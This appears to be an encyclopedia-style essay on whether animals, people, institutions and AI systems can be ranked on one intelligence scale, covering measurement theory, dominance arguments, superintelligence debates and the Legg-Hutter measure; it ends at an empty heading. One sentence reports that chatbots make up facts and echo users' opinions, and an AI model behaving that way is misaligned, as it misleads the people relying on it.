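# Can minds, societies and technologies be ranked on one scale of intelligence?

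## What it means to rank minds, societies and machines

Writers on intelligence often rank animals, people, institutions and machines in one order, called a ladder, scale or hierarchy. They place insects below dogs, dogs below people, a research institute above any one of its members, and some future machine above them all. This order is important in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), where "superintelligence" means a level above humanity. Researchers disagree about whether any such order exists, and those who accept one do not always mean the same kind of order.

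In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call the version of the single scale common in AI debates the linear model. It puts "narrow" AI, meaning software that does one task or a few, at the bottom, followed by human-level general intelligence and then superintelligence. A narrow system ranks below people even if it beats them at its task. The computer Deep Blue, for example, outplayed humans at chess but ranked as less intelligent overall because it could do nothing else. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote a passage from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* in which a machine starts far below the "human baseline", reaches it, then matches the combined intellect of all humanity, and finally goes far beyond that. The passage places a person, a civilisation and a machine on one axis. Forecasts of explosive growth need the same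 axis, because plotting intelligence as rising exponentially over time assumes that it is a quantity.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the linear model, as the writer Kevin Kelly did before them. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. Their definition is broad enough to cover a bee, a ministry and a language model, so it is a useful working definition for comparing them.

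### The great chain of being

The idea of ranking beings on a ladder is much older than computers. Aristotle wrote in *The History of Animals* that nature proceeds "little by little" from lifeless things through plants to animals, and he described sea creatures that he could not confidently class as plants or animals. According to *The Great Chain of Being* (1936), by the historian of ideas Arthur Lovejoy, Aristotle did not believe that all organisms form one ascending sequence, because he saw that a creature superior in one respect may be inferior in another. Yet Aristotle also sorted animals into eleven grades by how developed their offspring are at birth, with man at the top, and he graded all living things by their "powers of soul", from nutrition in plants up to reason in man. Later naturalists and philosophers took from him the idea of a single *scala naturae*, or ladder of nature.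 Neoplatonists such as Plotinus joined it to Plato's view that a perfect source must bring every possible kind of being into existence. Medieval theologians inherited the resulting idea of a chain running from things that barely exist up to the most perfect being, with each link differing as little as possible from its neighbours. Lovejoy writes that most educated men accepted this without question until the late eighteenth century.

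### Three meanings of "higher"

In the chain of being, a thing's rank was its degree of perfection. Plotinus, as Lovejoy describes him, treated any difference of kind as a difference of excellence. People today who call one thing "higher" than another may mean something more specific. They may mean that it is more capable, achieving more on a stated range of tasks with stated resources. They may mean that it is more highly organised, with more levels of parts nested inside it, as a colony is made of ants and each ant is made of cells. Or they may mean that it is worth more, so that its survival or welfare should count for more when somebody has to choose between them.

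An airline and one of its pilots can rank differently depending on whether we compare their organisation, capability or worth. The airline is more highly organised, since the pilot is a part of it. Neither is more capable at everything. The airline can carry thousands of people across a continent in a day, which no pilot could do alone, but it may need a month of meetings to settle a question that the pilot could answer in a second. As for worth, hardly anyone thinks that the closure of an airline is in itself a greater loss than the death of a pilot.

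Bostrom drew part of this distinction in an earlier essay, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, where he denied that companies or the scientific community are superintelligences, even though they perform tasks that no individual can.

Capability and worth are harder to keep separate because people intuitively connect them. According to *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), the moral status people attribute to a non-human animal correlates strongly with its general intelligence, and the same will probably hold for AI systems. These perceptions could be wrong. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that intelligence may matter morally only because, in familiar animals, it goes along with something else, such as sentience (the capacity to feel). The two might not go together in a machine with a very different make-up. If so, showing that a machine is more capable than any human would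 not help settle its moral standing.

### Kinds of order and kinds of scale

A total order is a ranking in which, for any two things, either one stands higher or they tie. People's heights form a total order. A partial order ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. Levels of organisation, taken strictly as parts and wholes, are only partially ordered. An ant colony stands above each of its ants, but the colony and an oak are unranked because neither contains the other. Both kinds of order must be transitive, meaning that if X stands above Y and Y above Z, then X stands above Z.

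The natural partial order for capability is dominance. One system dominates another if it does at least as well on every task considered and better on at least one. Aristotle's grades of soul were ordered this way, since each grade had all the powers of the grades below it and added one of its own. He also described creatures that are superior to others in one respect and inferior in another, and in those pairs neither creature dominates.

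Assigning numbers is a second step, and it requires assumptions. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) proposes applying to AI the representational theory of measurement, which Krantz, Suppes and others developed in the twentieth century. The theory concerns whether numbers can represent a relation among things, here "is at least as capable as". A scale of capability is a function *f* such that *f*(X) ≥ *f*(Y) exactly when X is at least as capable as Y. Of any two real numbers, one is larger or they are equal, so such a function can exist only if the systems also form a total order. If some pairs of systems are unranked, no assignment of single numbers represents the relation accurately, and anyone who publishes one score per system has ranked those pairs anyway.

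Even where a scale exists, its numbers may show only order. The psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose classification of scales is the usual one, called such scales ordinal. His example is the hardness of minerals, which the Mohs scale grades from talc at 1 to diamond at 10. A mineral with a higher number scratches one with a lower number, but scratch tests don't establish that the step from 9 to 10 equals the step from 1 to 2. Any other rising series of numbers would record the same results. Measuring the distances requires a different instrument. *From Ordinality to Quantity* suggests comparing the ten Mohs minerals with an exact measure of rebound, taken from the bounce of a hammer dropped from a fixed height.

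An interval scale has equal steps as well as order. On the Celsius scale, the rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same as the rise from 20 to 30. But its zero is a convention, the freezing point of water, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as kelvins, adds a true zero. The same two temperatures are about 283 and 293 kelvins, so the warmer is roughly 1.04 times as hot. Stevens also matched statistics to scales. In the table that *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces, the median is suitable for ordinal data, while the arithmetic mean requires at least an interval scale. People who average test scores rarely check whether the scores meet this requirement.

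### Four systems and three kinds of task

Suppose an examiner tests four systems on three kinds of task and marks each system out of 100 on each task. The last two columns give each system's weighted average, first with the tasks counting equally and then with the first task counting for half and the other two for a quarter each.

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Equal weights | Weights ½, ¼, ¼ |
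|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 50 | 60.0 | 67.5 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 55 | 61.7 | 61.25 |
| C | 50 | 35 | 45 | 43.3 | 45.0 |
| D | 95 | 75 | 60 | 76.7 | 81.25 |

C does worse than A and B on every task, so it ranks below both in any average that gives each task a positive weight. D does better than the other three on every task, so it ranks first in any such average.

The order of A and B, however, depends on how the tasks are weighted. A is a specialist in the first task, and B is ahead on the other two. B leads with equal weights, but A leads by more than six points when the first task counts for half. A smaller change is enough to put A ahead. If the second and third tasks are weighted equally, A overtakes B once the weight on the first task passes 7/19, or about 37 per cent, compared with 33 per cent under equal weighting. Someone who wanted A to win could therefore do so with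 weights that look reasonable.

In general, every set of positive weights ranks X above Y exactly when X dominates Y. If their scores differ and neither dominates, each leads on some task, and an examiner can rank either one first by putting nearly all the weight on a task where it leads.

Like the choice of weights, the spacing of the marks can reverse the order of A and B. If the marks on the first task are only ordinal, like Mohs numbers, a second examiner may space them differently as long as she keeps their order. She might give C 50, B 60, A 96 and D 98. With equal weights, A now averages 62 and B still averages 61.7, so A is ahead even though no system has performed differently. The re-marking doesn't change which systems dominate others, because dominance depends only on the order within each task.

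### Superintelligence, and three questions about rank

The mathematician I. J. Good gave an early definition of what people now call superintelligence. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design still better ones. Bostrom (2014) defined superintelligence as an intellect whose cognitive performance is far above the human level "in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel).

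I. J. Good's definition requires a machine to dominate humans by a wide margin, beating whoever is best at each activity. In the table, the best marks among A, B and C are 90, 70 and 55, and D scores higher on each, even though A and B have no settled order between them. A superintelligence in Good's sense could therefore exist without a single scale of intelligence. Critics of a single scale sometimes write as if rejecting it also meant rejecting superintelligence, but that doesn't follow from Good's definition.

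Bostrom's wording is looser because "virtually all" allows exceptions, and one exception is enough to break dominance. If D scored 45 on the third task instead of 60, B would come out ahead by 57 to 53 when that task carries four fifths of the weight and the others a tenth each. Those weights are odd, as a defender of the definition could fairly object, but the objection relies on a judgement about which tasks matter, and "domains of interest" doesn't specify whose interest decides.

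It helps to ask three separate questions about any proposed ranking of minds, societies and machines: whether they can be ordered at all, whether that order forms a single line, and whether distances along the line mean anything.

Some researchers reject a single scale from the outset. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, describe a spectrum of views. Realists, at one end, take intelligence to be one universal capacity that systems approximate more or less well, while pluralists, at the other, take it to be many capacities with no common measure. For example, desert ants find their way home by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled, which works in a featureless desert but would fail badly in a forest. A realist sees ants and humans as solving the same problem, path planning, in two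 ways, whereas a strict pluralist thinks the analyst has invented the shared problem. If the strict pluralist is right, the column headings in a table like the one above are mistaken, however the columns are weighted.

Humans and AI systems attempt some of the same tasks, such as addition and anagrams. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) cites evidence that their errors correlate, given a good measure of each item's difficulty. A common scale seems to make sense for those tasks, at least. It is far less clear whether one exists for an ant and a parliament.

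A milder view rejects only the single scale. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) describes intelligence as a space of many dimensions, in which a bacterium, a crow, a child and a language model occupy distinct regions. Some systems can still be ranked in such a space. C and D, for example, sit at different points in a space of three dimensions, and D is still above C. But there is no guarantee that every pair has an order. How often pairs like A and B occur is an empirical question. They would be rare if abilities rose and fell together across systems, as they tend to do across people, a pattern psychologists summarise with a general factor.

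Claims about how far apart systems are in intelligence need the most support but often have the least. Bostrom, following the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, suggests that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. Comparing these gaps requires something close to an interval scale. Saying that one system is twice as intelligent as another requires a ratio scale, with a true zero of intelligence. The Kardashev scale grades civilisations by their energy use, which has a true zero but is not a measure of intelligence.

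The scoring rule in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* produces ratios without such support. An assessor rates each of a system's mind-like traits as low, moderate or high, gives it 1, 2 or 3 points, and adds up the points. To compare two systems, she divides one total by the other and squares the result, so a system with 10 points counts as 2.04 times as "minded" as a system with 7. But low, moderate and high are ordinal grades, so 0, 1 and 2 points would label them equally well. With five traits, this change would reduce the totals to 5 and 2, and the first system would count as 6.25 times as minded as the second, although their order would stay the same.

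## The philosophical arguments for and against a single scale

### Many dimensions and the centre fielder

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, made a blunt case against the single scale in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his website The Technium. He wrote that because intelligence has more than one dimension, the phrase "smarter than humans" has no meaning. His argument has this form:

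1. Intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and long-term memory, and each varies along its own continuum.
2. No single measure combines them.
3. Without such a measure, nothing can be smarter than humans overall.
4. So "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

Kelly supports the first premise with the example of a squirrel, which can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns. No human could do this, though the squirrel is dim in other respects. He supports the second premise with a challenge to rank eight animals, including a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, from least to most intelligent, and says there is no scientific evidence for any such ranking. That is a fair objection to people who make one, but it shows only that nobody has the measure yet. Kelly allows that the animals might all have the same general intelligence, and ends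 by conceding that somebody might discover a universal metric.

He also argues by analogy with evolution. The ancestors of every living species reproduced successfully for some three billion years, so cockroaches are as highly evolved as humans and there is no ladder of evolution. Likewise, he says, there is no ladder of intelligence. This doesn't follow, because equally evolved species can still differ in how well they do something, as eagles and moles do in how well they see.

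The third premise is the one that fails outright. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, explained why in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. Playing centre field in baseball takes several skills, among them running, throwing, judging pitches and hitting with power. Yet every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at it than Felten, because each of them beats him by far at every one of those skills. His argument, the dominance reply, needs only two premises:

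1. One system can be better than another on every dimension, however many dimensions there are.
2. A system that is better on every dimension is better overall.
3. So "smarter than humans" can have a meaning even if intelligence has many dimensions.

This is enough to defend I. J. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, which requires only dominance. A reader of Felten's post objected that we know the component skills of a centre fielder but not those of intelligence. Not knowing them makes dominance hard to confirm, since somebody can always propose another dimension to check, but it doesn't make the idea incoherent.

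Kelly's essay even contains an example of dominance. He lists some two dozen possible minds that would be superior to ours in some way, starting with "a mind like a human mind, just faster in answering". Such a mind would do everything a human mind does, but faster. It might not count as smarter, but it would be better at thinking by any standard that gives some credit for speed.

### Choosing the weights

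Dominance does not rank pairs in which each side is better at something. Chilson and Schwitzgebel concentrate on those pairs and begin with the standard people usually apply to them, the human level. They call it shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled. It shifts because people revise it whenever a machine reaches it. Mastery of chess, for example, once looked like a pinnacle of intellect but stopped counting once machines had it. The standard is arguably unprincipled because nothing singles out our species. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, despite being bad at human skills such as spelling. A standard modelled on humans rewards language, which comes easily to us, and plays down our tiny working memory and slow arithmetic.

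The complaint that the tests keep shifting is the weakest. Deep Blue showed that a system can play superb chess without the other abilities that go with chess skill in people, so dropping chess as a test of general ability was a sensible correction.

Vagueness is more serious, and it leads to the central argument of the paper:

1. An overall score requires a list of kinds of task and environment, with a weight for each.
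2. Many lists and weightings are about equally plausible, and they produce very different scores.
3. No single underlying capacity exists that could settle which of them is right.
4. So any overall score is arbitrary.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that if Model X gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different number. They are more tentative about the third premise, saying it is "not clear" that general intelligence is a robust phenomenon. They follow the psychologist Howard Gardner, who held that people have a set of specific aptitudes rather than a single general one. Working out the positions of objects in a cluttered room takes complex processing, but it isn't obvious that this belongs in the same construct as solving verbal puzzles. Yet leaving vision out would exclude a large part of what brains do and of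 what AI researchers have tried to build.

Realists about intelligence deny the third premise. In Oldenburg and colleagues' analysis, realists hold that intelligence is one universal capacity, that science can discover the process behind it, and that researchers can rank systems by how well they approximate that process. This ranking depends on commensurability, the assumption that all forms of intelligence can be compared along one dimension or a small set of them. Realists therefore argue for a scale on which a system is more intelligent the closer it comes to the ideal.

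Realism allows for a single scale but doesn't establish one. Even if the ideal exists, ranking systems by their closeness to it requires a way to measure closeness. Two systems can fall short in different environments, and deciding which falls further short means weighing those environments against each other. The Legg-Hutter measure of universal intelligence, a formula realists often cite, includes a weight for every environment. Oldenburg and colleagues note that the existence of an optimal algorithm wouldn't by itself rank all systems on one scale, since different systems might be optimal under different resource limits.

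The evidence fits both views equally well. Language models improve smoothly on many kinds of task as developers enlarge them. Realists take this as a sign of one general capacity, while pluralists take it as a sign that developers have optimised for their own tests. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, whom Oldenburg and colleagues use as their example of a pluralist, quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who likened claims of progress in AI to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. One would expect broad improvement if there were a single capacity, but also if more data and computing power raised many separate capacities together.

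If, as strict pluralists hold, intelligence is whatever lets a creature cope with its own surroundings, then every surviving species has it and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Oldenburg and colleagues accept this consequence and suggest that other properties would then be more useful, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents. Strict pluralists also treat comparisons across systems as category errors, which is hard to maintain about chess, where the rules determine who has won. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a study of how alien the minds of language models might be, describes intermediate approaches that treat a machine as radically non-human but still compare it with humans on dimensions such as planning and learning.

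### Vague comparisons that are still true

If Chilson and Schwitzgebel's three premises are right, no particular score is the correct one, but it doesn't follow that every comparison is arbitrary. In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023) explain this distinction for words such as "healthy", "athletic" and "intelligent", which depend on several underlying dimensions. If Suzy has the better heart and Bill the better joints, it may be unclear who is healthier, but both are healthier than a man in intensive care.

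Their starting point is a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 about combining voters' preferences, with dimensions now in the place of voters. Assume that each dimension supplies only an order and that nobody can compare amounts across dimensions. If there are finitely many dimensions and at least three things to rank, no rule for combining the dimensions satisfies all of these conditions:

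- It works for every possible set of orders and always delivers a complete, transitive ranking.
- It puts X above Y whenever X is higher on every dimension.
- It ranks X and Y using only their own positions, whatever else is being compared.
- No single dimension always decides the result.

Taken at face value, this result would make both "healthier overall" and "more intelligent overall" incoherent. D'Ambrosio and Hedden find that implausible, because people use such words successfully all the time. One way to avoid the conclusion is to rank by dominance alone and accept an incomplete order, but they object that this leads to "rampant incompleteness", with far too many pairs left unranked. Another is to ignore combinations of abilities that are possible but wildly unrealistic. They give the example of a person with extremely high verbal ability and extremely poor spatial reasoning, who is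 so unlikely that a rule for ranking intelligence might not have to cover the case. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect machines to have just such combinations, so this approach works less well for AI than for people. It may not be enough even for people, since versions of the theorem hold for narrower ranges of cases.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden favour using richer information than order alone and accepting that several ways of combining the dimensions are then admissible. A comparison is determinately true if it holds under all the admissible ways, determinately false if it holds under none, and otherwise indeterminate. This ranks more pairs than dominance does. If system D in the earlier table scored only 45 on the third task, it would no longer dominate B, but it would still rank above B under every weighting that gives each task at least a fifth of the total weight.

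Both sides of the dispute already make comparisons that don't depend on picking one weighting of abilities. Bostrom, in the passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel criticise, wrote that the AI of 2014 was far below the human baseline "on any reasonable metric". Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". The everyday ladder they describe on Schwitzgebel's blog (2026), which runs from humans down through apes, cats and frogs to nematodes, could also hold under all admissible weightings, even if frogs beat cats at catching flies.

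The remaining dispute is over which weightings are admissible, and the complaint about unprincipled standards applies here too. A dolphin might give echolocation a weight that no human examiner would consider. The best answer is that a ranking's purpose limits which weights are admissible. An employer deciding whether software can replace her staff has good reason to weight tasks by their importance to her business. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can accept that, since they treat general intelligence as relative to the goals and environments of interest. But their argument rules out ranking minds by intelligence as such, without stating a purpose.

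### Distances and the speed of progress

The computer scientist Ernest Davis had raised a narrower objection before Kelly wrote. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, was concerned with how fast machines would pass us:

1. Bostrom expects a machine of human intelligence to become vastly more intelligent soon afterwards.
2. His case relies on treating intelligence as a quantity with a well-defined, one-dimensional value, for which he writes differential equations.
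3. Nobody has a useful measure of intelligence across animals, or even a definition, and the things we can measure, such as brain size and processing speed, have no known relation to it.
4. So the case for a fast transition is much weaker than it looks.

Davis agrees that the gap between Einstein and the village idiot is tiny compared with the gap between a man and a mouse, and calls this "true and important". But he denies that engineers will therefore need much longer to get from mouse to man than from an average man to Einstein. The processes that made Einstein exceptional are rare, so we know less about them than about the ones all people share. This objection would hold even with a perfect scale, because equal steps in intelligence need not take equal amounts of work. Davis adds that a large gain in intelligence may bring little power. Bostrom compares a future machine's relation to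 us with a man's relation to a mouse, and Davis asks what would follow if it were more like an elephant's relation to a mouse.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, answered in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015) that the argument doesn't depend on a single dimension. Bostrom had called the single dimension a simplification and offered his equations only as illustrations. He had also written that we would have no idea what a future AI with an IQ of 6,455 could actually do. MIRI preferred a version by the philosopher David Chalmers that doesn't mention intelligence. Humans can probably create systems that are better at programming than humans are, and those systems can create better programmers still. Programming ability correlates with various reasoning abilities, so those abilities will explode too unless something intervenes.

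Chalmers's version moves the difficulty to the premise that different abilities are correlated. If a system's programming ability improved greatly while its persuasion or engineering remained much weaker, it would be a superb programmer but far from a general superintelligence. MIRI lists whether abilities would improve together as one of its core questions. It also sees no obvious reason why a single number should summarize an advanced AI's abilities even as well as the general factor summarizes human test scores.

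The word "explode" raises a separate problem because it describes a rate of growth, which seems to require a scale with meaningful distances. Measuring time can partly make up for the lack of such a scale. If each system beat its maker at every kind of programming task and built its own successor in half the time its maker had taken to build it, the process would be a runaway one by any ordinary standard. Describing it requires only a partial order and a measure of time.

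Davis and MIRI also disagree more directly about time. Davis says that running a machine ten times faster only saves time, because the slow machine could do the same things if its owner waited. MIRI replies that saving time is exactly what worries it, because a group of artificial scientists working a million times faster than human ones could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. MIRI's argument is stronger wherever there is a deadline or an opponent. But MIRI grants that some discoveries would have to wait for equipment such as a particle accelerator. Kelly makes the same point at greater length against people who expect thinking alone to cure cancer.

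### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept the criticism of the scale and think that it changes little. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer their own question with a no and cite Davis as a source of the objection. They then argue as follows:

1. Animal intelligence is not a single scalar quantity, yet humans far outstrip chimpanzees.
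2. So one kind of mind can far outstrip another without a single scale.
3. Biological brains have limitations that AI doesn't share, and nothing guarantees that AI will stall near the human range.
4. So AI could far outstrip humans.

The step from the first premise to the second is valid, and it is a good answer to the claim that many dimensions rule out large gaps. But humans don't dominate chimpanzees. A commenter on *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, bets that a chimpanzee would beat an athletic man at planning a path through the trees and knowing which branches to avoid. So "outstrip" must mean something looser, perhaps that humans come out ahead on every reasonable weighting of the dimensions.

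A ranking of intelligence could also refer to power. Humans decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests, and chimpanzees have no comparable power over humans. We can compare power without weighting different abilities. But these comparisons may not produce a ranking, because X might be able to defeat Y, Y to defeat Z, and Z to defeat X. This hardly matters for Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because the danger they describe involves only machines and humans.

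Yudkowsky and Soares's evidence for the gap between humans and chimpanzees is less straightforward. They point out that human intelligence "put us on the moon", but the people who did that worked in large organisations and inherited centuries of science. A person alone in a forest with no tools would not outstrip a chimpanzee by nearly as much. Some of the gap is therefore between human societies and chimpanzee groups, and it would take further argument to show how much is between individual minds.

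The third premise supports only a possibility, not a forecast. Kelly asks what evidence we have that humans aren't already at the limit of intelligence. For some dimensions he provides it himself, noting that calculators exceed us in arithmetic and search engines in memory. The critics dispute whether the same will be true of nearly every dimension.

### Whether a differently built mind would beat us at everything

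Critics respond to the dominance reply that dominance is coherent but unlikely. Kelly predicts that AIs will exceed us in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better". Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the fullest reasons, building on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider.

Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, describes chatbots as "savant systems", which combine extreme abilities with significant deficits. They can write a ten-page paper in seconds, but they make up facts and tend to echo their users' opinions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add counting to the deficits. Schneider groups savant systems with superintelligences under the name "hyperintelligence". She contrasts both with "strict" artificial general intelligence, meaning a system whose cognitive performance is indistinguishable from a normal human's. Engineers would have to dumb down a chatbot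 to make it match us, so she expects that machines will never go through a stage of being just like people. Anyone who waits for that stage as a warning could fail to notice superintelligence. Schneider allows that a savant system might become superintelligent.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel generalise this into the idea of strange intelligence. Familiar intelligence thinks and acts as we do, and strangeness is a matter of degree, so that a dog is less strange to us than an octopus, and an octopus less strange than an AI. Their argument against dominance is this:

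1. AI systems differ radically from humans in architecture, environment and goals.
2. Minds that work differently succeed and fail in different places.
3. So even very capable AI systems will probably remain worse than humans at some things.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel illustrate the second premise with adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make an image classifier mislabel them. A 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers respond consistently to real features of the images that people can't see, though critics of AI often cite such errors as proof that the classifier understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that a bizarre mistake reveals a blind spot, as optical illusions do in humans, and that we can infer little from it about a system's general ability.

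However, the second premise doesn't rule out dominance, because it concerns only the shape of a profile and not its height. A machine could have strengths and weaknesses quite unlike ours and still be better than us even where it is weakest. To reach their conclusion, the critics need a reason why some abilities would stay low. Kelly cites the engineer's maxim that nobody can optimise every dimension, and infers that a general mind will always lose to specialists. But trade-offs apply among designs with similar resources. Professional centre fielders presumably face a trade-off between power and speed, for example, yet they beat Felten at both. A general system can also use specialists, such as a calculator for arithmetic and a chess program for chess. Kelly grants that machines as a class already surpass an individual's physical feats, so his prediction depends partly on what counts as "one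 entity".

The chance that a machine beats humans in every domain also depends on how many domains there are. Suppose a machine has a 95 per cent chance of beating humans in each domain, independently of the others. Its chance of winning in all of them is about 60 per cent if there are ten domains and about 0.6 per cent if there are a hundred. With a hundred domains, it would win in 95 on average, so it would almost certainly fail I. J. Good's definition but have a good claim to meet Bostrom's, which requires only "virtually all" domains. The critics' argument is therefore strong against complete dominance but much weaker against superintelligence as Bostrom defines it. The argument weakens further if machines that succeed in one domain tend to succeed in others.

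Some of their examples of machine weakness no longer hold. The LessWrong writer asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a text of exactly 269 words and received 401. He also complained that it was bad at the video game Pokémon, but soon added a correction because Gemini had finished the game. A commenter reported that OpenAI's o3, released the day after the post, had written a text of the requested length. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed and solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics.

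The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of puzzle games with no stated rules or goal. A score of 100 per cent means finishing every level at least as efficiently as people who see it for the first time. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, report that the best verified score on its semi-private games rose from 0.51 per cent in March to 7.78 per cent in July. In September the benchmark's operator announced, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), that Astra had scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The same model reached 99.9 per cent with a different harness, according to EconoTimes (2026). Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100 per cent by December with a special setup. The low scores in spring had looked like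 evidence of a fundamental weakness, but they were partly due to the setup, and the weakness had gone by winter.

Machines may still have strange profiles. When a commenter on the LessWrong post asked its author to extrapolate, he predicted that AI would soon be superhuman at complex analysis and group theory but only moderately good at ordering pizza. Another commenter replied that AI would go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years, so a single line would be good enough for a graph. The reply is partly right. A machine that is behind humans on every task ranks below them however the tasks are weighted, and one that is ahead on every task ranks above them. The weighting matters only while a machine is ahead on some tasks and behind on others, which is also when people most want to know how it compares with humans.

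Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main examples, interpreting everyday visual scenes and manual dexterity, are harder to assess because games on a grid of coloured squares test neither. Dexterity also fits awkwardly with their warning that it would be unfair to leave a server in the desert without power and call the language model on it incompetent. It seems similarly unfair to mark a model down because nobody has given it hands. Yet if intelligence is the capacity to achieve goals in environments, a system without hands has less of it in a kitchen, and a robot body could change its rank there without changing the model.

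## Mathematical measures of intelligence and the orders they produce

Chilson and Schwitzgebel objected that an overall score requires somebody to choose the tasks and their weights, and that many choices are about equally plausible. A formula could meet this objection if it included every possible task and took the weights from mathematics instead of human taste. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed such a formula in *Universal Intelligence* and wrote that it allows direct comparisons between agents "on a single scale".

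### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then make this definition exact in four steps.

1. An agent is anything that receives information and chooses actions, such as a program or a person pressing buttons. Formally, it is a rule that gives the probability of each next action, given everything that has happened so far.
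2. An environment is a rule that answers each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number. The agent's goal is always to collect reward, so the environment sets the task by fixing what earns it. No environment pays more than 1 in total.
3. The agent's value in an environment, V, is the total reward it can expect there.
4. The agent's score is the sum of its values in all computable environments, each multiplied by a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the complexity of the environment.

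In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. Suppose a correct guess earns 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. If the coins are fair, an agent that always guesses one head is right half the time, so its value is 0.5. If they are biased, an agent that keeps count and adjusts its guess will do better.

The weights have to be unequal, because there are infinitely many environments and equal weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter base them on Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something on a chosen reference machine. The reference machine is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to specify has a weight of 1/1024. The whole formula is

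Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where Υ is the score, π is the agent, and the sum runs over every computable environment μ.

This weighting is a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers, but its next value is 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, and Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward the same preference.

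The measure gives every agent one real number, so it produces a total order. Legg and Hutter check this order against intuition. An agent that acts at random comes near the bottom. Deep Blue ranks below a simple learner that only keeps a table of which actions have brought reward, because the learner can exploit regularities in many environments, while chess counts for little in the score. They are less sure where humans rank. Much of the human brain is specialised for data from human senses, and they suggest that humans might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms. The formula therefore supports the linear model's low rank for narrow AI, but it may not support the model's high rank for humans.

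### AIXI, the agent at the top

AIXI, an agent Hutter had defined before the measure existed, has the highest possible score. It uses the weights as the initial probabilities of being in each computable environment, with simpler ones more likely, and updates these probabilities after each observation. It then chooses the action with the highest expected future reward across the environments that remain possible.

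No other agent earns more reward than AIXI on the weighted average across environments, but AIXI doesn't earn the most in every environment, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues explain in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), AIXI's first place is unsurprising because the measure scores agents on the same weighted mixture of environments over which AIXI maximises reward.

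Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that the lowest score belongs to AIXI's "twin sister", an agent just as capable that tries to minimise its reward. A score of zero therefore doesn't mean zero intelligence, so the scores don't form a ratio scale. The natural score for an agent that acts at random is 1/2, and one can choose the reference machine to give it that score. Since no agent reaches 1, treating the scores as a ratio scale would then imply that nothing could be even twice as intelligent as the random agent.

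Nobody can compute the scores exactly. A programmer may find shorter programs for an environment, but no general method can prove that she has found the shortest. Legg and Veness therefore warn in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that building a practical test from the measure is not straightforward. Being unable to compute exact scores limits what we can know about the order but doesn't rule one out. The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem.

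### How the reference machine changes the order

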